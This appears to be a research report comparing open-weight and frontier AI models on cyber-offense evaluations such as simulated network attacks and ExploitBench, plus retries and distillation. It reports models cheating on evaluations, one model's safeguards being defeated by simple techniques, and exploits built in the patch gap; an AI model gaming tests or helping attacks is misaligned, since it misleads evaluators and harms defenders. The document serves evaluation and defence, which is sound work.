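A trailing model is often much cheaper, so its user can afford several attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 - (1-p)^n. On METR's curves, R1-0528 has a 33% chance of success on 92-minute tasks, where o3 has 50%. Two attempts would raise R1-0528's chance to 55%, above o3's chance with one attempt.

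The formula fails because attempts are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours illustrate the effect. If it always solves a third of these tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest, its overall success rate is 50%. Four independent attempts at that rate would raise the chance of at least one success to 94%. In this case, four attempts would raise it to only 65%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 67%.

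A trailing model has more tasks that it never solves. If it always solved a sixth of the tasks, had an even chance on a third and never solved the other half, it would score 33% with one attempt per task, like R1-0528. Two attempts would give 42%, and unlimited attempts would bring it to 50%, the frontier model's score with one attempt. METR's results for individual tasks suggest this pattern is realistic. On tasks beyond a certain length, Kimi K2 Thinking failed almost every time, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes succeeded. Six failures don't prove that a model has no chance of solving a task, so it might solve a few of the tasks that seem impossible for it if it had a hundred attempts.

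Someone must also recognise the successful attempt. METR's tasks come with a scoring program, but most real work does not. In the example of two independent attempts, each with a 33% chance of success, a user who picks one at random gets a correct result 33% of the time. A user who picks the right one four times in five when only one is correct gets 46%, still short of o3's 50%. Checking a day's worth of code can take hours, and checking takes longer as tasks get longer.

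Retrying the whole task also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, the weaker model needs six attempts to match the stronger model's single-attempt success rate at 32 steps, and about 230 at 128 steps. Checking after every step works far better. If a test catches each mistake and the weaker model gets one retry per step, its per-step reliability rises from 95% to 99.75%. It then completes 92% of 32-step tasks, compared with 72% for the stronger model without retries.

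The stronger model can also retry, so retries help a trailing model catch up only when the trailing model is cheap enough to run many more times, the task is within its ability, and there is a reliable way to check the results. Attackers sometimes have such a check without extra work, because it is clear whether a break-in on a simulated network succeeded.

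## Cyberattack tests: short exercises and simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the same models on short hacking exercises, sorted by difficulty, and on long attacks against simulated company networks. Its results therefore come closer than most to separating the effects of difficulty and length. In July 2026, the best open-weight model was four months behind on the exercises, at every level of difficulty, and nearly seven months behind on the main simulated network. This suggests that the gap widens more with length than with difficulty. The evidence is thin, though, because the extra lag amounts to one closed-model release and the later stages of the network attack are also more difficult.

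### The exercises and the network

Each exercise tests one skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the exercises by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. It used 70 of the 96 exercises in the full suite so that it could compare new models with older ones.

| Level | Typical solver | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
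| Apprentice | one to three years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | ten years or more | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each exercise, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI, no model could complete the expert exercises before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

The main simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and must reach a protected database and take data from it. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the steps form nine milestones for measuring progress. AISI gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and reports the average number of steps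 completed.

The exercises are short only compared with the simulated network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that six exercises in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. But each exercise is self-contained, while on the network a model has to keep track of what it has learned about many machines, and one step it cannot complete can block everything after it.

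### The lag on each test in July 2026

On the short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5.

| Open-weight model | Exercises: comparable closed model | Lag | The Last Ones: comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
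| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

The last figure is a minimum because V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier on cyber skills, so some closed model may have reached V4 Pro's level even earlier. Both open-weight models therefore lagged further on the long attack than on the exercises. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges.

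The lag had been longer the year before. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier.

Outside estimates of the gap are roughly the same size. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber tests but still judged it significantly weaker than the best closed US models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the lag of GLM-5.3, the next model in the series. Like the main index, the cyber version cannot show whether the lag depends on task length. Epoch AI also cautions that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

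### Length or difficulty

GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models at all four difficulty levels of the short exercises. If open-weight models fell further behind as tasks got harder, it should have matched an older model on the expert exercises than on the easy ones. This result is the best reason to think that the extra lag on the simulated network comes from the length of that task.

However, the four levels provide less evidence than they seem to. Strong models probably solve nearly all of the easiest exercises, so most of the information must come from the 27 practitioner and expert exercises, only eight of which are expert level. As a rough calculation, suppose cyber tasks behave like METR's software tasks, with a slope of 0.85, and the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's February 2026 estimate. If a model with a four-month lag scored 50% on the expert exercises,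 a model with a seven-month lag would score about 9 points lower, a difference of less than one exercise. AISI could therefore easily have missed a lag that grew with difficulty.

The longer lag on the network is also a coarse measurement, because AISI dates an open-weight model by the closed model it resembles, and closed models come out months apart. GLM-5.2's two lags differ only because it matched Opus 4.5 on the network and Opus 4.6 on the short exercises. Those are consecutive releases, less than three months apart. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and many exercises.

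The simulated network also doesn't isolate the effect of task length. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that fails at step 20 may have lost track of the task after many hours of work, or it may not know how to do that step.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. If small errors were multiplying over a long task, as in the previous section's example, GLM-5.2 should have fallen behind gradually from the start. A sudden stall looks more like one obstacle that Opus 4.6 could get past more often. But the stall would look the same if GLM-5.2 worked well until its record of the attack grew too long to manage. AISI says that the runs alone cannot show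 whether a stall comes from missing cyber skill or from a failure to sustain a long plan.

To learn why a model stalls, evaluators could start it at the step where it usually stops, with a clean summary of everything found so far. If it still fails, it lacks the skill for that step, and if it gets through, the length of the earlier work was the obstacle.

Clark, in *Import AI 465*, gives a third explanation for the longer lag on the network, which is that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalize less well than closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the idea is reasonable. Developers can prepare their models for familiar short exercises, while a network attack combines skills in an order that no exercise covers. If the explanation is right, the lag should also be longer on any unfamiliar test, long or short, so AISI's results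 cannot confirm it.

### Kimi K3 on The Last Ones

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. In one of its ten runs, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack.

That one run pulls up Kimi K3's average, so the other nine must have ended around step 15. The best US models completed the attack in six or seven runs out of ten, and even their failed runs usually got further than Kimi K3 did, ending around step 22.

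The last steps of the attack may be harder than the first. If a model were equally likely to fail at every step, one that averaged 17 steps would complete the attack in about one run in four, and one that averaged 28.5 would complete it in about eight in ten. Both Kimi K3 and the US models completed it less often than that. With so few runs, the shortfalls could be chance, but harder late steps would also produce them. That makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to the length of the task.

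Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, a surprisingly short lag and shorter than either of GLM-5.2's. But in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, and Kimi K3 succeeded far less often. On long tasks, the lag in completing a task once can be very different from the lag in completing it more than half the time.

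How much Kimi K3's lower reliability matters depends on whether failed attempts have consequences. If its chance of success is 10% per run and the runs are independent, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success, the same as a single run by the best US models. This is only an illustration, because the true chance per run could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. On a real network, a competent security team might well stop the attack after the first failed attempt. AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

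Kimi K3 has no published score on AISI's exercises, so its two lags cannot be compared. The joint team ran only some of its tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. The team's other main result comes from ExploitBench, which tests exploit building. AISI had planned to repeat the full comparison once the weights were public but had listed no such result by late October.

### The complaint about token limits and generic set-ups

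Some security practitioners think AISI underrates open-weight models. They say Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens and probably hit the 100-million-token limit before reaching its best result. They also object that AISI runs every model in the same standard agent program, which suits some models better than others. A few who use GLM-5.2 for security research rate it above Opus 4.6, although it scored lower in AISI's network test.

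The 100-million-token limit is tighter than it sounds. AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. That is far below what Anthropic charges for new text, so most of the tokens must come from the model rereading its own history, which is cheaper. CAISI's weighting would count 100 million tokens of pure rereading as only 2 million. A model that takes many small steps rereads more and uses up its budget sooner.

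But the token limit also constrains closed models. When AISI raised the budget for the short exercises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used all 96 exercises, the two open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before. On the simulated networks, AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, which gain the most from larger budgets. If so, lifting the limit could widen the gap between Kimi K3 and the best US models. GLM-5.2 seems to have stalled rather than run out of tokens.

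The complaint about generic set-ups has more merit. AISI accepts that its method probably understates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune anything for them. Tuning can have a large effect. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th of 18 models. When the firm paired it with purpose-built software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it on task, it rivalled Anthropic's Mythos, which had scored 67 points more.

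Sonnet 5 is a closed model, and Booz Allen has not tested open-weight models in this way, though it suspects that capable combinations of open-weight models and software already exist. The result is still relevant to why GLM-5.2 stalled. If better software can keep a weaker model on task for longer, then part of the lag on long attacks comes from the software, and anyone who builds a better version can reduce that lag without changing the model. Closed models would presumably improve too, and Booz Allen's comparison does not show how much Mythos would gain from the same software.

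AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, with models sometimes reaching a result in ways the test designers did not intend. This could also inflate scores. If closed and open-weight models cheat at different rates, the measured gap between them is off by an unknown amount.

### How fast the frontier moves

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. It measures each exercise by the time an expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the exercises and asked experts to estimate the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

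In November 2025, AISI estimated that the frontier's horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. That estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above this trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

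The exercises no longer measure the frontier well. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it also solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Open-weight models may have been no closer to the frontier in capability in 2026 than in 2025, even though their apparent lag shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. If the frontier sped up from a doubling every eight months to one every 4.7 months, the older lag was worth 0.75 to 1.25 doublings and the newer one 0.85 to 1.5.

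The other reading is that the frontier was already doubling every 4.7 months throughout 2025 and AISI's first estimate was too slow. The older lag would then equal 1.3 to 2.1 doublings, and open-weight models would have caught up somewhat. AISI dates its 4.7-month trend from late 2024, which favours this reading, but the fit uses only a handful of models. Either way, the 2026 range leaves out the newest jumps. AISI notes that GLM-5.2's result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did.

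### Harder ranges

Frontier models have since completed the ranges as well. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

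GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11. GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster. Its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, also trails it, though the two had looked close on short tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85% on two groups of short challenges where GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On a third group, the two models scored 51% and 52%. On Zero Energy, one of them always succeeded and the other never did.

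This resembles the pattern for open-weight models, which suggests that other models can also fall behind on long attacks. It does not show how much the gap grew. With a score of 100% on the short challenges, we can't tell how far ahead GPT-6 Astra was there, and the difficulty of Zero Energy may lie between the two models' abilities. AISI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

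Zero Energy is more realistic than The Last Ones but still easier than a well-run company network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, as CAISI had done in its July tests. The next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which should help show which part of an attack stops a weaker model.

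AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far and expects to test other developers' models later. The lag of open-weight models at this level can't be measured until one of them is tested.

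## Exploit development: how long the hardest step stayed with a few models

An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to make the software do something its owner never allowed. The most severe kind lets an attacker run any code on the target. Before April 2026, AI models could rarely build that kind on their own. That month, Anthropic gave a limited group of defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which often could. By the end of August, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which sometimes could. The delay was between four and eight months, depending on what counts as catching up, and GLM-5.3 still built these exploits less often than the best closed models.

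### How ExploitBench scores a model

ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All the flaws date from after 2023. The model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, so it does not have to find the flaw. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can.

A program runs each exploit and checks which of 16 capabilities it achieved. The mildest amount to little more than crashing the software, and the most severe is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a model that achieves arbitrary code execution on a flaw gets all 16 marks for it. The overall score is the percentage of marks earned across the 41 flaws.

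ExploitBench's milestones help test whether the gap widens on harder tasks. Every model faces the same flaws, so mild and severe milestones differ in difficulty but not in subject or in how public the test is. However, the flaws are public, so models may have read about them in training.

In early July 2026, CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. Mythos Preview's odds of earning a mark were therefore about five times GLM-5.2's.

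### Kimi K3 and the most severe milestone

Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 the same test. It scored 32%, clearly better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24% this time. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals don't explain this result.

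Kimi K3's zero out of 41 at the top milestone is lower than the overall scores would predict. Suppose the strongest models scored 78% overall, the figure Z.ai later published for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Their odds of earning a mark would be 7.5 times Kimi K3's. If the odds ratio were the same at the top milestone, Kimi K3 would be expected to reach it on about five flaws, and the chance of zero would be under 1%. If the strongest models scored lower than 78%, the overall odds ratio would be smaller and the expected number higher, making the zero even more surprising.

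Kimi K3's gap was wider on the hardest step, whether measured in odds or in points. This is among the clearest cases of widening in the tests so far, although it concerns one model and one piece of software. Distillation, discussed in the next section, may be part of the reason.

### From a restricted model to a downloadable one

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that offered up to $100 million of free use to organizations searching important software for flaws.

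Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some observers had thought it no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch attributes that impression partly to some evaluators having tested an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The difference was visible on newer tests such as ExploitBench.

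Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks. During that time it tested the safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. It then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

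The improvement over GLM-5.2 took two months. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The gain came from further training of the same base model, including practice on cyber tasks. An open-weight developer that is behind on a hard skill may therefore not need a new base model to acquire it.

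### GLM-5.3 on the same 41 flaws

On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute provided an outside check of Z.ai's own score, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report. The institute gave each model one attempt per flaw and sorted outcomes into five levels of severity. The top level includes arbitrary code execution and one slightly lesser capability.

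| Model | Overall score | Flaws on which it reached one of the top three levels | Flaws on which it reached the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 52.1% | 31 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6% | 19 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.0% | 5 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

In this test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8, a closed model from a leading American company. GLM-5.3's odds of reaching one of the top three levels were 3.6 times those of Opus 4.8, and its odds of reaching the top level were 9.7 times as high. Opus 4.8 reached the top level only once, so the second ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 80 and doesn't prove that the gap grew. Opus 4.8 was also not the strongest closed model at exploits, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both beaten it in CAISI's July tests.

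GLM-5.3 compares less favourably with the best closed models. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 flaws, against about 20 for the strongest models in July, an odds ratio of 4.6. If those models again scored 78% overall, and the odds ratio were the same on the hardest step as overall, GLM-5.3 would be expected to succeed on about nine flaws, close to its actual seven. GLM-5.3 therefore does not seem to share Kimi K3's extra weakness on the hardest step.

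The Japanese result also shows that an evaluator can easily underrate a trailing model. In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, far below its predecessor, because it never submitted its work for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, and the score rose to 52.1%. Four weeks earlier, after testing GLM-5.2, the institute had concluded that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

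Its corrected score is close to Z.ai's 54.4%. CAISI's score was higher, at about 61%, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw. Running GLM-5.3 once on all 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw, so repeated attempts are affordable.

The test runs V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser, and uses flaws that developers have already fixed, so a high score does not mean that a model can break into a browser.

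### Four assessments and four delays

Four organizations assessed GLM-5.3 between September and October 2026, and their results imply different delays.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was around four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI had found the same lag for GLM-5.2 in July. GLM-5.3's large gain on ExploitBench kept pace with the frontier but did not narrow the gap.

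In Anthropic's assessment of 29 September, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, an odds ratio of 1.2. If that counts as catching up, the delay was a little under five months, from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. A finding that a downloadable rival is dangerous supports the company's choice to restrict its own model and its case against releasing such weights. But near parity is awkward for a company that sells the stronger model. In the Japanese tests, run by a body with no model to sell, GLM-5.3 also built working exploits. The claim about safeguards has weaker support, because Anthropic tested its own safeguards. Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests and never defeated those of its Claude models.

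In mid-October, Barry used Epoch's cyber index to estimate the lag at six to seven months. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI scores Mythos Preview at 165 and the leaders at that time, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at 171.

The security company Irregular published the fourth assessment in late October. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that closed models had gone through the same progression, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Counting from GPT-5.2, the delay is at most about eight months, and it is shorter if GLM-5.3 is as good as a later closed model in the series.

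| Assessment | What counts as catching up | Closed model it matches | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | similar average ability on cyber tests | one from about April 2026 | around 4 months |
| Anthropic | nearly the same rate of working attacks | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI | similar score on the cyber index | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, March to April 2026 | 6 to 7 months, counted to October |
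| Irregular | completing some multi-stage scenarios | GPT-5.2 or later, December 2025 onwards | up to 8 months |

Much of the disagreement between CAISI and Epoch comes from the end date. Epoch measured the age, as of October, of the frontier level that open-weight models had reached. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks by then, and counting to their release instead lowers Epoch's figure to roughly five months.

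The rest comes from which skills were measured. Anthropic measured one skill, at which GLM-5.3 is good. Epoch's index also covers cyber ranges, finding flaws and other work, and on that index GLM-5.3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview. Its lag behind that model was already over six months in mid-October and still growing.

Irregular's scenarios, like The Last Ones in the previous section, require many dependent steps, and GLM-5.3 again looks weaker on them. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, an odds ratio of 30 relative to GLM-5.3. The scenarios were not identical and the numbers are small, so the true ratio could be as low as 3.

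Mythos Preview is a closer comparison. It succeeded in 29.2% of all runs on Irregular's benchmark, according to Epoch's June analysis. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 3 of 13 scenarios, so if each scenario had the same number of runs, it succeeded in at most 23% of runs. GLM-5.3 almost equalled Mythos at building exploits, but it probably trailed Mythos on whole attacks, as long as the scenarios were comparable.

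### Finding flaws spread earlier than exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and open-weight models were much closer to the frontier at finding flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's figures for two benchmarks. On CyberGym, where a model must trigger a known flaw given a description of it, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, an odds ratio of 3 in Mythos 5's favor.

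Z.ai says its GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation. But Epoch suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so this contrast is weaker evidence than it looks.

Other evidence suggests that the ability to find flaws was never as concentrated in a few models as the ability to exploit them. In June, Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than its predecessors at developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software that earlier AI tools had already scanned, said the model found one minor new flaw and raised four false alarms.

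However, 21 large organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Epoch could not tell how much of this rise came from a better model and how much from Project Glasswing's spending on the search.

Memory also complicates tests of finding flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. If open and closed models both remember the original code, both will look better at finding flaws than they are, and the gap between them will be hard to see.

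### What a model can do and what it refuses to do

Two models can be equally able to build an exploit even if one refuses to do it. CAISI therefore measures refusals separately from capability, using the versions of closed models that ordinary customers get.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's private set, but none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it without malicious framing. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. These models' low scores on hard tasks therefore reflect their ability rather than refusals.

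The same separation matters for judging who has access to a dangerous ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came with several safeguards, including systems that screen risky requests. Critics told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that these become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. CAISI makes the same point about GLM-5.2.

A closed model's safeguards run on the company's own computers, so someone without special access may get more help with an attack from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses. The frontier's lead in capability mainly benefits the company that has the model and the partners it approves.

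### Biology and AI research

The gap has been measured far better for cyber skills than for any other dangerous capability. In biology, the public evidence is mostly about refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but refused more often than other Chinese models. CAISI's test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that confidently gave wrong answers could score as high as one that gave correct ones.

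General science tests suggest that the knowledge gap is small. GLM-5.2 was 4 to 5 points behind GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond, which both include biology. These tests use exam-style questions with short answers, so they don't measure how much a model would help with practical laboratory work, where the harder steps lie. If the gap widens on those steps, as it did for Kimi K3 on exploits, these tests wouldn't detect it.

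The ability to automate AI research could also be dangerous, because whoever had it could improve models faster than anyone else. The nearest comparison comes from Epoch, which gave six leading models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from its own work, such as building data tools and designing research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, but no model met Epoch's standards reliably. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and open-weight models struggled even with those.

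This result is weak evidence that the gap is wider on research than on ordinary coding. Epoch's tasks reflect the work of a research organization rather than a lab that trains models, and the result does not show whether open-weight models fell further behind on the harder, open-ended tasks. The closed models also fell short on those tasks, so the gap there may have been smaller because no model did well.

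As of autumn 2026, the cyber abilities still most concentrated in a few models were reliable code execution on difficult targets and long attacks with many dependent steps. The ability to find flaws had already spread widely. Too few tests have been published in biology and AI research to say how concentrated abilities are in those fields.

### Whether the delay helps defenders

The delay may have helped defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If developers repair a flaw in that period, attackers with a later open-weight model cannot exploit that flaw against people who have installed the repair.

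Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that their cyber risk had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month without much visible harm, and Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the original argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert now expects an expensive period in which the industry learns a new way of working with software, and sees strained response teams as a sign that the system is working.

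The wave of disclosures is hard to interpret as evidence for either side, because disclosures can rise when attackers have better tools or when defenders search harder. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one of several things an attacker needs.

However, a few months may be too short to rely on, because finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Epoch AI. Many organizations take far longer than a browser to install updates, so they can stay exposed even when a flaw is fixed quickly.

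AISI also found that open-weight models' lag in cyber capability had shrunk. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

The delay also helps some defenders more than others. Z.ai argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than to a few organizations chosen by a closed-model company. During the months when only Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview, everyone else had to wait for those partners to find and fix flaws in software they all used. Z.ai's objection is weaker if the partners chose the most widely used software, as Anthropic says they did, but it applies fully to a small company's own code.

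In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe doubts that the hardest step is the right one to watch. Saxe argues that no single task holds up most criminal hacking, and that a private agent that helps with many ordinary tasks could transform it. GLM-5.2 could already do that in June, although it never reached the top level on ExploitBench. If Saxe is right, the months in which only a few models could reliably build the most severe exploits protected people mainly from attackers who needed such exploits, and much less from criminals who use simpler methods.

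## Distillation and other ways of catching up

Trailing developers catch up partly by training on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation, and partly by having their own models practise on tasks a program can check. In experiments, distillation cheaply passes on a stronger model's way of reasoning, but the smallest models trained this way lack much of its knowledge. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between frontier and trailing models distillation closes. US companies attribute tens of millions of exchanges with their models to Chinese developers, but the public evidence doesn't show what those developers gained.

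### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the good answers and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on them. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each training update makes the student slightly more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Worked solutions are more useful than bare answers because the student can learn the steps.

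A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what it did in successful attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers using its Claude models to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, and DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers.

Distillation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur, so a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will rarely learn anything from 100 attempts at it. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's solutions can raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

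Distillation requires a modest amount of text. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Epoch estimates that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

### What a student keeps as problems get harder

Early evidence on distillation was discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the training data did not cover.

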